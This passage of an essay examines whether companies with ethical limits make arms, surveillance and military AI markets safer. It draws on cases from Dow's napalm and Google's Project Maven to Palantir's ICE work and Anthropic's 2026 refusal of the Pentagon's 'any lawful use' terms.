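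Anduril and Helsing make a different version of the safer-participant argument. Palmer Luckey and four colleagues founded Anduril in California in 2017, and Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded Helsing in Munich in 2021. Both companies argue that democracies need advanced weapons to deter countries such as Russia and China. In their version, the worse actor is a hostile state rather than a less scrupulous company. Replacement share is almost irrelevant here, because a sale to Germany or the United States takes no business from Russia's arms industry. The companies intend the market to grow because they want democracies to have more weapons.

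Whether that growth is good depends on what the weapons prevent. Ukraine's defence against invasion is a strong argument for it, and Helsing has supplied Ukraine with thousands of strike drones. But rival states also buy weapons in response to each other's purchases, as Morocco and Algeria do. A cheap autonomous weapon might deter an attack or lead the other side to build its own, and a company that profits either way is not the best judge of which is more likely.

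Helsing made the clearer promise about customers, which was to sell only to democracies. Its main customers have been European governments, which it would probably have wanted anyway, and German export law already restricts arms sales to other countries. No outside body enforces the promise or decides which countries count as democracies. Paragon had a similar rule, but Italians were still targeted with its spyware. But governments have fewer opportunities to use strike drones like Helsing's against domestic critics.

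Luckey has argued that the American government, not a technology executive, should decide which countries may buy Anduril's weapons. The company therefore talks about arming the United States and its allies, a broader group than democracies. In November 2025 it announced a joint venture with EDGE, a state-owned arms company in the United Arab Emirates, and the UAE agreed to buy 50 of the venture's drones. The UAE is an American partner but an authoritarian monarchy, so the sale was consistent with Luckey's principle but would not have met a rule of selling only to democracies.

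Anduril and Helsing both moved quickly into making weapons. Anduril began with surveillance towers and now makes armed drones and cruise missiles. Helsing began with software for existing weapons and announced its own strike drone, the HX-2, in December 2024. Neither company broke a promise by doing this, because neither had pledged to avoid lethal products. In June 2025 Anduril raised $2.5 billion at a valuation of $30.5 billion, and Helsing raised €600 million in a round led by the investment company of Spotify founder Daniel Ek. Investors and competitors have copied their method of developing weapons with private money before a government orders them. There is less evidence that competitors have copied Helsing's rule of selling only to democracies.

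### Did they change the rules on autonomous weapons?

The Pentagon issued its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012, five years before Anduril existed. It requires that the weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use. The policy does not require a person to approve every strike. The Pentagon revised it in 2023 but kept this approach. German governments had also rejected lethal weapons entirely outside human control before Helsing made any weapons.

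Anduril says a person must be responsible for decisions to use lethal force, and Helsing says an operator stays "in or on the loop" for critical decisions. A person "in the loop" approves an attack, while a person "on the loop" supervises and can stop it. These commitments closely follow what the companies' governments had already decided. No public evidence shows that either company made its government's policy stricter or would refuse a lawful order for a more autonomous weapon.

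The companies may still change what the rules mean in practice. Helsing says that the HX-2 can search for and attack targets without a continuous data connection, which makes it useful where Russia jams radio signals. An operator who has lost contact cannot call off the attack. The operator may have used some judgment in choosing the target before the connection failed, but has much less control than "on the loop" suggests. Luckey reasonably argues that a landmine cannot tell a school bus from a tank, and that an autonomous weapon that can might kill fewer civilians. Outsiders could check this only if governments published test results and records of mistaken strikes, which they rarely do.

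### How capture works

Capture often starts when a company builds a product around one buyer. By 2020, HSI employees in more than 200 offices used Palantir's case management system for their daily work. Palantir had limited its ICE work by branch, accepting HSI but not ERO. In January 2025 Trump ordered HSI to give priority to immigration enforcement, which changed the branch's mission. To keep to the spirit of its limit, Palantir would have had to drop an existing customer. Extending the system to ERO took less effort and brought in money.

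ICE's $60 million equaled about 2% of Palantir's 2024 revenue, too little to force the company to work for it. The federal government as a whole has more leverage. It paid Palantir $953 million in the third quarter of 2026, or 41% of total revenue, according to *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* (Dina, 2026). A company that refuses one agency may worry about its contracts with the others, as Paragon might if it refused ICE. Commercial customers in the United States now bring in slightly more, $984 million, which should make Palantir freer to refuse, but so far it has taken on more immigration work. *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (Tang, 2026) reports that ICE dropped a planned competition in October and moved its visa-screening system onto Palantir's software instead.

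New investors add pressure because they pay for growth that has not happened yet. In May 2025 the stock market valued Palantir at nearly $300 billion, about a hundred times the previous year's revenue. Shareholders who buy at that price need the company to win far more business. But they could not have ordered Karp to take the ICE contract, because special shares give Palantir's founders close to half the votes regardless of how much stock they own. Investors have more power at a company without such shares, as NSO's lenders did.

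Staff turnover also makes it easier for management to drop further limits. Employees who joined because of a limit tend to leave when the company drops it, and their replacements have accepted the new policy by applying. Brianna Katherine Martin, a strategist at Palantir for almost three years, resigned in May 2025 over the company's expanded work with ICE. She had earlier found its approach to such questions "refreshing, transparent, and conscionable". But turnover explains only part of the change at Palantir, which had the same chief executive and the same head of privacy in 2026 as in 2020.

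The last safeguard to fail is a board of advisers without a veto. Advisers can warn the company, and their names reassure customers and the public while they stay. Axon's executives could benefit from that reassurance in 2019, when the board's advice was easy to follow, and still ignore its vote in 2022, when the founder, Smith, badly wanted to build the drones. No police force seems to have demanded the drones, so this was a founder overruling his advisers rather than a company giving in to a customer. A veto would have guarded against either.

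Palantir fits the pattern best, but Karp may simply have changed his mind. People familiar with the project told The Washington Post that executives saw Trump's election as a mandate for stricter border control, and that Karp had moved closer to Republicans after the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. Karp says scepticism about immigration had always been the progressive position. Palantir's convictions and its revenue changed in the same direction, so an outsider can't tell which caused the change in the other.

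In November 2026, Palantir CEO Alex Karp told Politico that he agreed with Trump's admission that the deportation campaign had gone too far. "I'm glad he's saying in public now what I've been saying in private," he said, as quoted in Raw Story's *CEO who powered ICE's technology now says Trump's deportations went too far* (2026). So Karp had believed for some time that the campaign was going too far, while Palantir kept supplying ICE and defending the work in public. He may have thought he could do more good by arguing from inside, but nothing he has disclosed shows that this changed what ICE did.

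### Should suppliers set the limits at all?

Palantir explained its position in a 2025 letter, published in Amnesty International's *Palantir* (2025), which said that contractors should not set government policy and that the company was "not an oversight authority" over the executive branch. Luckey makes the same point about arms exports. There is a good democratic argument for this position, because voters can remove a president but not Karp. Trump had campaigned openly on deportation, and a company that blocked the policy would be putting its own preferences above the result of an election. Few people who want Palantir to refuse to work with ICE would be happy if a software company refused to help a government they supported enforce environmental law.

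The argument is strongest where the supplier is hardest to replace. If ICE was right that only Palantir could meet its deadline, a refusal would have come close to a veto, at least for a while. Where ten companies could do the work, one that refuses is only choosing its customers, because the policy can go ahead without it.

Amnesty agreed that Palantir should not set policy but said that it must still avoid contributing to abuses. Under the UN Guiding Principles, which Palantir says it follows, companies have that responsibility whatever the government decides. Declining a contract is different from setting policy, because the government can still hire someone else or build its own system, as HSI tried to do. Deferring to an elected government can also mean supporting unlawful actions. Federal judges had repeatedly ruled that the deportation campaign exceeded the administration's authority.

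Palantir has not been consistent about leaving limits to the government. In 2020 it refused lawful work for an elected government on human rights grounds, and in 2026 it told EFF that legal duties were only "the floor" for its assessments. A company may reasonably leave all limits to the government, but it then can't claim that its values make it safer than other law-abiding contractors, which would accept the same limits. It could still claim to be safer because its software has stricter access controls or fewer errors, which others could test.

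If the limits are left to elected officials, those officials also need to know what they are limiting. In June 2025, ten members of Congress asked Palantir for information about its federal contracts. That December, The Washington Post reported that ICE and Palantir had declined to disclose how many people Immigration OS tracked, which agencies' data it used, or what protected people from mistaken identity.

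## What happened when firms refused a sale or gave up a product?

A company that declines a contract rarely stops a government from getting what it wants, but it may delay the product, make it more expensive or help bring about a rule that applies to every seller. The case for a careful company entering a dangerous market, rather than staying out, depends partly on what happened when other companies refused.

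### Dow and napalm

Napalm is jellied petrol that sticks to whatever it burns. In 1965 Dow Chemical began making a new formulation in Torrance, California, for the US Air Force. Reports of burned Vietnamese villagers soon led to protests against the suppliers. The other manufacturers eventually stopped, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, but Dow continued. It faced more than two hundred campus protests and a boycott of its plastic food wrap, although only ten employees worked on napalm and it earned about 0.25% of the company's revenue.

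*Ethical Responsibilities in Military-Related Work* (Contakes and Jashinsky, 2016) describes how Dow defended making napalm without arguing that another company would make it if Dow did not. Dow's chairman, Carl Gerstacker, first called the company "a supplier of goods to the defense department and not a policy maker", much as Palantir would later describe itself. Its president, Ted Doan, then went further, saying that Dow had made its own moral judgment of the government's long-range goals and supported them, that it would stop if despotic leaders took over, and that it would accept the blame if history proved it wrong.

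Dow's board spent two days in 1967 discussing the ethics of its napalm contract. It relied on government assurances and on doctors who had seen few napalm burns in Vietnamese hospitals, although hospital records leave out people who die before they arrive. A manufacturer could do little to make napalm itself less cruel, but Contakes and Jashinsky fault Dow for not asking about the rules of engagement, which let American forces treat villagers as legitimate targets if they had neither moved to designated hamlets nor tried to expel the guerrillas.

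Dow's contract expired in May 1969. Rumours spread that the company had deliberately bid too high, though Contakes and Jashinsky note that Dow's official history contains no evidence of this. A Californian newspaper article, Beachcomber's *Napalm Burned at City Hall*, says that Dow gave up the work because of bad publicity. It is therefore uncertain whether Dow refused the business or lost it.

The government soon had another supplier. Science for the People's *Who Are the Mad Bombers?* lists a contract for 4.5 million pounds of napalm that went to American Electric, also in California, on 11 July, about two months after Dow's expired. Another, for $9.2 million of napalm-filled bombs, followed in October. Few people knew that Dow had stopped. Time's *Corporations* reports that students at Notre Dame locked up a Dow recruiter in protest after the company had stopped making napalm. American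 Electric sold no famous household product, so a consumer boycott of the company would have been much harder to organise.

An international protocol restricted the use of incendiary weapons near civilians in 1980, and the United States accepted it with a reservation in 2009. Nothing suggests that Dow's departure contributed to either decision.

### Google's exit from Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to use AI to find objects of military interest in drone footage. Google had a contract worth about $9 million to work on it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the contract, some resigned, and Google agreed not to renew it. Google then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

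Other companies were doing Maven work within about a year. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reports that Microsoft started in 2019, for about $30 million, and Amazon in 2020, for about $20 million. The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) names Palantir as a third replacement. Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who uncovered the Microsoft and Amazon contracts, questions the claim that Palantir took over the project from Google, because so many companies worked on it. Poulson (2023), *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, dates Palantir's $91.2 million Maven contract to September 2020.

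Maven then grew far beyond what Google had worked on. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines many kinds of intelligence on one map and lets a user choose a target, compare the available weapons and order a strike. *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B* (Maher, 2025) reports that the Pentagon raised one contract's ceiling from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. No one has shown that Google's exit slowed this development, though it may have done so a little in 2018 and 2019.

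Google also gave up less than it seemed to. Later in 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, citing possible conflicts with its principles. Tech Inquiry, Poulson's research group, points out that Google lacked some of the required certifications and was almost certain to lose to Amazon or Microsoft.

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who heads its AI laboratory, DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained why in a post quoted by Fortune (2025), writing that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security". Anduril and Helsing defend their work similarly. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the new principles, presented them as part of the company's regular review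 of its policies.

Google's return to military work offers a rough test of the safer-participant argument. If staying out had denied Google a chance to influence how the Pentagon used AI, returning should have given it some influence. In spring 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that the agreement contains wording that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock, said Google must also remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use. He thought OpenAI's contract was somewhat stricter, but OpenAI had published less of its text. This evidence suggests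 that Google returned with little influence over how the Pentagon would use its models.

About a thousand people signed a letter against the deal, but this time the company did not give way. A former engineer who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened the staff's position. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, the researcher Alex Turner describes months of failed lobbying inside the company. The engineer Sofia Liguori left over military contracts that October (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Employees had forced the 2018 refusal on reluctant managers, and no one outside the company could hold Google to it once employees lost their leverage.

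No law followed that would have stopped the work Google had declined to do. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles under which its AI should be responsible and traceable, but they do not forbid any of that work.

### The companies that renounced landmines

At first, one company's restraint seems to have spread through the landmine industry. No American company made antipersonnel mines from start to finish, because the Pentagon's main contractors bought parts from many others. *Exposing the Source* (1997), a Human Rights Watch report, identified 47 companies that had worked on mines, their components or the systems that scatter them. Human Rights Watch asked each company to renounce any future part in the business. Seventeen agreed, seventeen declined in writing and thirteen did not reply.

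In July 1996 Motorola became the first company to promise to do "everything reasonably possible" to avoid knowingly selling parts for antipersonnel mines. A film shot in Cambodia in 1995 had shown one of its chips inside a Chinese mine, and Human Rights Watch had then found its parts in American mines too. Motorola sent its subsidiaries a forty-page manual on how to comply. Siliconix, Microsemi, Kemet and others then made the same promise in nearly the same words, and TLSI simply endorsed "the new Motorola policy".

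The copied wording is good evidence of Motorola's influence, though campaigners helped spread the promise. Raytheon mentioned Motorola's statement in its own letter of refusal, which suggests that Human Rights Watch was showing the statement to companies as a model.

Companies also gave up little income by making the promise. Human Rights Watch found no company for which mines seemed to be a significant source of income. It believed that American production had stopped in November 1996, and the Pentagon had no plans to buy more mines until at least 2004. Alliant Techsystems, the company with the most at stake, refused to make the promise. It had won $336 million in contracts for antipersonnel and antitank mines between 1985 and 1995, and said it was "irresponsible" to suggest that companies like itself had contributed to the world's landmine problem. Raytheon had sold the part of its business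 that made the components, but it also declined because it did not like to formally renounce any line of business.

A few companies stopped supplying parts for mines or gave up the option of supplying them again. Plastics Products, a small Minnesota firm, told a mine manufacturer that it would mould no more parts and would return the tooling. Dyno Nobel, an explosives company in Utah, at first kept open the possibility of supplying components again. The Norwegian government owned most of its parent company and had banned mine production in Norway. Dyno Nobel renounced mines within days after Norwegian journalists asked whether the ban applied to an American subsidiary.

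The following year Multinational Monitor, a magazine critical of corporate power, put the number of renunciations at 19. No company needed to fill the gap, because the Pentagon was not buying. In December 1997 more than 120 states adopted a strong rule by signing the Ottawa Treaty, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. The United States did not sign. The companies probably contributed little to the treaty, since Congress had halted American exports in 1992, many governments had already stopped production, and Canada and a coalition of campaigners led the push for it.

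### Textron's safer cluster bomb

Textron, an American aerospace company, sold its CBU-105 as safer than other cluster bombs. Ordinary cluster bombs scatter small bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. The CBU-105 instead released forty small warheads with sensors to detect vehicles. A warhead that found no target was supposed to destroy or disarm itself.

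From 2008 the United States allowed exports only of cluster munitions that failed less than 1% of the time. Textron's CBU-105 was the only one the government considered to meet that standard (Abramson and Jensen 2016, *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production*). The safer design gave Textron an export market that its competitors could not enter. The government announced sales to seven countries, including India, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, while most of the world's states were joining or preparing to join a treaty that banned the weapon.

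The Saudi-led coalition used the CBU-105 in Yemen in 2015. Human Rights Watch (2016) found warheads that had failed to separate or explode, and evidence that the coalition was using cluster munitions in civilian areas, which the terms of sale prohibited. A photograph it published shows a canister from an attack on a cement factory's quarry with two of its four warheads still attached. These finds cannot establish a failure rate without a count of the warheads dropped, but they are reason to doubt a figure of under 1%. Even a low failure rate would not have protected people living where the bombs fell.

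In May 2016 the Obama administration suspended transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia, and in June the House of Representatives came within twelve votes of making the suspension more durable. Textron announced on 30 August that it would stop producing cluster bombs. In its filing to regulators it cited "reduced orders" and the difficulty of getting approval for sales in the "current political environment". Its spokesman called the bomb "a smart, reliable air-to-ground weapon" in AFP's *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production* (2016), and the company did not concede that anything was wrong with it.

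The United States had budgeted no new money for the weapon since 2007, so Textron depended on foreign orders that Washington had become reluctant to approve, partly because of protests. Human Rights Watch describes how a reporter in Providence, Textron's home city, wrote about the bombs in Yemen and drew in local Quaker activists. The other remaining American producer, Orbital ATK, also said it had stopped production, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production*.

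No American company took Textron's place. The Saudi-led coalition could still get cluster weapons elsewhere, including Brazilian rockets that it also fired in Yemen. American policy did not become stricter either. In 2017 the Pentagon dropped its plan to stop using older cluster munitions with higher failure rates, and in 2023 the United States began sending artillery shells of this kind to Ukraine. Continued production of Textron's CBU-105 would probably not have changed what Ukraine received, because the shells came from existing stocks and the CBU-105 was dropped from aircraft. This weakens the argument a defender of Textron could make, that ending production removed a safer weapon and left a worse one in use.

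### States that left the treaties

States can also leave treaties. Lithuania left the cluster munition convention in March 2025, the first state to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined either treaty and has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine. Their governments argued that they could not safely give up a weapon that an invader would use against them. Finland, Lithuania and Poland announced plans to produce mines again.

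Manufacturers in these countries may now have a lawful buyer for a product that few companies had any commercial reason to make in 1997. If companies there keep to a renunciation like Motorola's, it will be better evidence of restraint than the original letters were, because it would cost them more.

The treaties still have some value despite the withdrawals. The Ottawa Treaty bound these countries for years, and each government had to win a vote in parliament and give six months' notice before leaving, whereas Google only had to rewrite a page on its website to change its policy.

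### Netragard and the market for exploits

Netragard, a small American security company, bought and sold exploits, code that takes advantage of flaws in software. It normally sold only to buyers in the United States, but made an exception for Hacking Team, an Italian spyware maker. In July 2015 an intruder leaked Hacking Team's files, which showed that its customers included Egypt and Ethiopia. Netragard said it had sold Hacking Team one exploit.

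Netragard's chief executive, Adriel Desautels, at first ended the company's relationship with Hacking Team and tightened the vetting of buyers. Within two weeks he closed the exploit acquisition programme. In Netragard's *Exploit Acquisition Program Shut Down* he wrote that the leak had proved that "we could not sufficiently vet the ethics and intentions of new buyers". In eWEEK's *Hacking Team Leak Could Lead to Policies Curtailing Security Research* he said that the company could not rely on its contracts either. Paragon later faced the same difficulty with its Italian customers but kept selling.

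Exploits were a minor part of Netragard's business. Dark Reading's *Big Bucks Bug-Brokering Program Shuttered* reports that the company had closed its exploit programme once before because buyers were taking too long to pay. The 2015 decision still looks sincere, since Desautels gave up a business he continued to defend. He believed that police and other legitimate users needed exploits, and said he would probably return to the business if regulators held buyers accountable for how they used them.

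Sellers of exploits had no trouble finding another buyer. In the same week, the French exploit dealer VUPEN launched a new company to buy exploits (Threatpost, *VUPEN Launches New Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Zerodium*, 2015). VUPEN must have planned this before Netragard left, so it was not a response, but it shows how little the market depended on one scrupulous broker. The US Commerce Department was already consulting on a proposal for export controls on hacking tools. It abandoned the proposal after security researchers objected, and a narrower rule took effect only in 2022. Desautels had instead wanted a rule aimed at the people who use exploits.

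### The face recognition pauses

Over four days in June 2020, during the protests over the police murder of George Floyd, three of the largest American technology companies stopped selling face recognition to the police. IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition to anyone. Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition software for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress passed a law to govern it.

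The speed suggests that each company noticed what the others were doing, but they were all also responding to the same protests and to years of research showing that face-matching software made more mistakes on darker-skinned faces. None had much police business to lose. Specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI already supplied many police forces and kept selling, so the withdrawals barely reduced supply. Axon's decision the year before to keep face matching off its body cameras mattered more, because Axon dominated its market.

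Congress never passed the law Microsoft asked for. Some states and cities restricted police use of facial recognition, though San Francisco had done so a year before the pauses. Virginia introduced a near-ban for local police in 2021 and replaced it with looser rules in 2022. In 2023, IBM accepted a British government contract that included face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said the contract was consistent with its policy because the system was not for mass surveillance, but few people would have inferred that distinction from its 2020 announcement.

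### Smith & Wesson's agreement

The American gunmaker Smith & Wesson tried to stay in its market under stricter rules. By early 2000 about thirty cities and counties were suing gun manufacturers over the cost of gun violence. On 17 March the company signed an agreement with the Clinton administration and several of these local governments. It promised to fit locks to its guns, develop "smart" guns that only their owners could fire, and supply only dealers who followed a code of conduct. The code applied to every brand the dealers sold and barred them from selling at gun shows unless every sale there required a background check.

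The National Rifle Association attacked Smith & Wesson for surrendering, and many gun owners and dealers stopped buying from the company. Its sales reportedly fell by about 40%. Customers could easily buy a comparable handgun from Glock or Ruger, so competitors filled the gap at once. The administration urged police forces to favour manufacturers that signed, but civilians buy most American handguns, and no other large manufacturer joined.

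Tomkins, the British group that owned Smith & Wesson, sold it in May 2001 for $15 million plus debts, having paid over $110 million for it in 1987. The Bush administration did not enforce the agreement. The new owner, a small company that made gun locks, kept one of the promised changes by building locks into Smith & Wesson's revolvers. Congress moved the law in the opposite direction in 2005, when it protected gunmakers from most lawsuits of the kind that had led Smith & Wesson to negotiate.

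Smith & Wesson signed to escape the lawsuits, but its experience is still a warning to any company that hopes to lead by example. Because it signed alone, its competitors gained business by refusing. If they had all signed at the same time, angry customers would have had few other manufacturers to buy from.

### Why some refusals spread

Other companies copied a refusal when it cost them little. The electronics companies that followed Motorola gave up almost nothing, and neither Amazon nor Microsoft depended on sales to police forces. None of these companies made an expensive sacrifice that its rivals then copied. The number of companies that renounce a product is therefore a poor measure of what their restraint achieved, because many renounce it only when the business is already disappearing.

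Whether a rival replaces the company depends mostly on the buyer. The Air Force still wanted napalm and the Pentagon still wanted Maven, and both had money and other suppliers. In the displacement formula, a buyer that has already decided how much it needs has a demand elasticity close to zero, so one seller's exit hardly changes how much it gets. By contrast, the American government had stopped buying mines and the CBU-105 for itself and was restricting their export, which left little market for a new supplier.

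A refusal is more likely to last if someone outside the company can enforce it. Dyno Nobel's majority owner was a government with a policy that journalists could quote back to it. Microsoft and Netragard each asked for a law that would bind others, but neither got the one it wanted. The chemical industry got its treaty after years of work with governments that had their own reasons to want one.

The quick replacements support the first step of the safer-participant argument, that someone else will make the product. They are much weaker evidence that a careful company would have made it safer. Dow supplied napalm for four years without changing how the Air Force used it, and Textron's better bomb opened export markets to a weapon that most states were trying to ban. A company that stays out at least avoids contributing its engineers and reputation to the work. Google's engineers were scarce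 enough in 2018 for their objections to matter to the company, but the Pentagon could find others. A refusal by the only company able to do the job would be a much harder test of whether a government can go elsewhere.

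## What happened when an AI developer set limits on military use?

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, it was harder to replace than Google had been when it gave up Project Maven. Anthropic's model, Claude, was already in use on classified networks, and the company says it was the first frontier AI developer to deploy a model there. The day after the refusal, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and within hours it had reached an agreement with OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals.

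### How Anthropic became a military supplier

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the history, most of which neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won similar agreements that summer.

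Anthropic allowed the military to do more with Claude than ordinary customers could. By January 2026 its rules for the Pentagon permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each exclusion in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) Fully autonomous weapons select and attack targets with no person involved, and Amodei said that today's AI was not reliable enough to power them. He added that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to help make the technology more reliable. This limit is therefore provisional, like Axon's promise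 not to sell face matching "at this time". Amodei did not specify how reliable the technology would have to be, or who would decide.

Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, for millions of people. Amodei argued that such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI.

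Both limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or switch off a model that the Pentagon had already installed. A spyware vendor can at least cut off a customer by withholding updates. Anthropic relied on the Pentagon's lawyers and officers to observe the contract, and it would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak.

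### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two exclusions. A critic could fairly call dropping restrictions at a customer's request a step towards capture.

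On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. xAI accepted such terms before Anthropic refused them.

An incident that month made relations worse. According to the Pentagon, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's account of the later appeal, identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the contractor as Palantir. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood. Amodei told officials that the company had no objection to the use, and nobody has shown that Anthropic tried to stop it. Still, a commander might wonder whether a supplier that asked such questions would object to a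 later operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei pointed out that the two threats conflicted, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

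Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He also said that the Pentagon was entitled to choose another contractor and that Anthropic would help with the transition.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also forbade any company that did business with the military to have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude even for non-military work, such as answering customers' emails.

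On 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, signed a memorandum calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The formal letters came the same day, under two different laws. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

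### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day of the deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two are very close to Anthropic's. OpenAI said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms, and that it opposed the designation of Anthropic.

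OpenAI's contract is weaker than its red lines. It permits "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. It bars the military from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Critics pointed out that this clause forbids only what other rules already forbid. The main rule, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each strike. A fully autonomous weapon that passed the Pentagon's review could therefore comply with the contract but still cross OpenAI's red line.

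OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen its limits. The published excerpt gives the directive's date. But the clause about human control does not specify today's policy, and a Pentagon lawyer could read it as referring to whatever policy is in force at the time.

OpenAI relied more on technical safeguards than Anthropic did. It would run its models only on cloud servers, with safety software it chose, and would keep updating the classifiers, programs that check for prohibited uses. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would be involved in the work. This is an advantage over Anthropic's arrangement, because a supplier that can detect a prohibited use may be able to block it. OpenAI said rival laboratories had removed safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. Judging by the evidence in court, that is a fair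 description of Claude Gov.

The claim that a model in the cloud cannot power an autonomous weapon is less convincing. OpenAI reasons that such a weapon would need the model on board. That is true of drones built to keep working after losing their radio link, like the ones Helsing designs for Ukraine. But a model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to a drone that is still connected, without a person checking them. Keeping the model in the cloud would not prevent this, though OpenAI's classifiers or engineers might catch it.

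Amodei was harsher in a memo to his staff, written within hours of the announcement and soon leaked. He called the safeguards "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about them "straight up lies". He was not a neutral critic, since he had just lost the customer to OpenAI. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

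OpenAI amended the agreement on 2 March. The original had ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", wording that might not have covered records anyone can buy. Under the new text, the military will not deliberately track or monitor Americans, including "through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

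The amendment addressed the gap Amodei had described four days earlier. It still covers only intentional surveillance, so an agency that collected Americans' data while looking for foreigners could say it had not broken the rule. But the amendment goes beyond existing law, which lets the government buy the data that the amendment restricts.

The Pentagon's willingness to sign OpenAI's agreement makes its quarrel with Anthropic harder to understand. In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, quoted by the Maryland radio station WFMD, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's limits would not have stopped the military from doing anything it wanted to do. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, the senior official Jeremy Lewin said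 that OpenAI and xAI had accepted a compromise that Anthropic "was offered, and rejected". Perhaps Anthropic could have had OpenAI's terms and judged them too weak. But the late February version lacked the clause on purchased data, so Anthropic would have had to give up its main point about surveillance to accept it.

### The ruling in California

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. The first, section 3252 of the law on the armed forces, dates from 2010 and concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines that risk more broadly, and challenges under it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington.

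Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the case about the 2010 law, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In March she suspended all three measures, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

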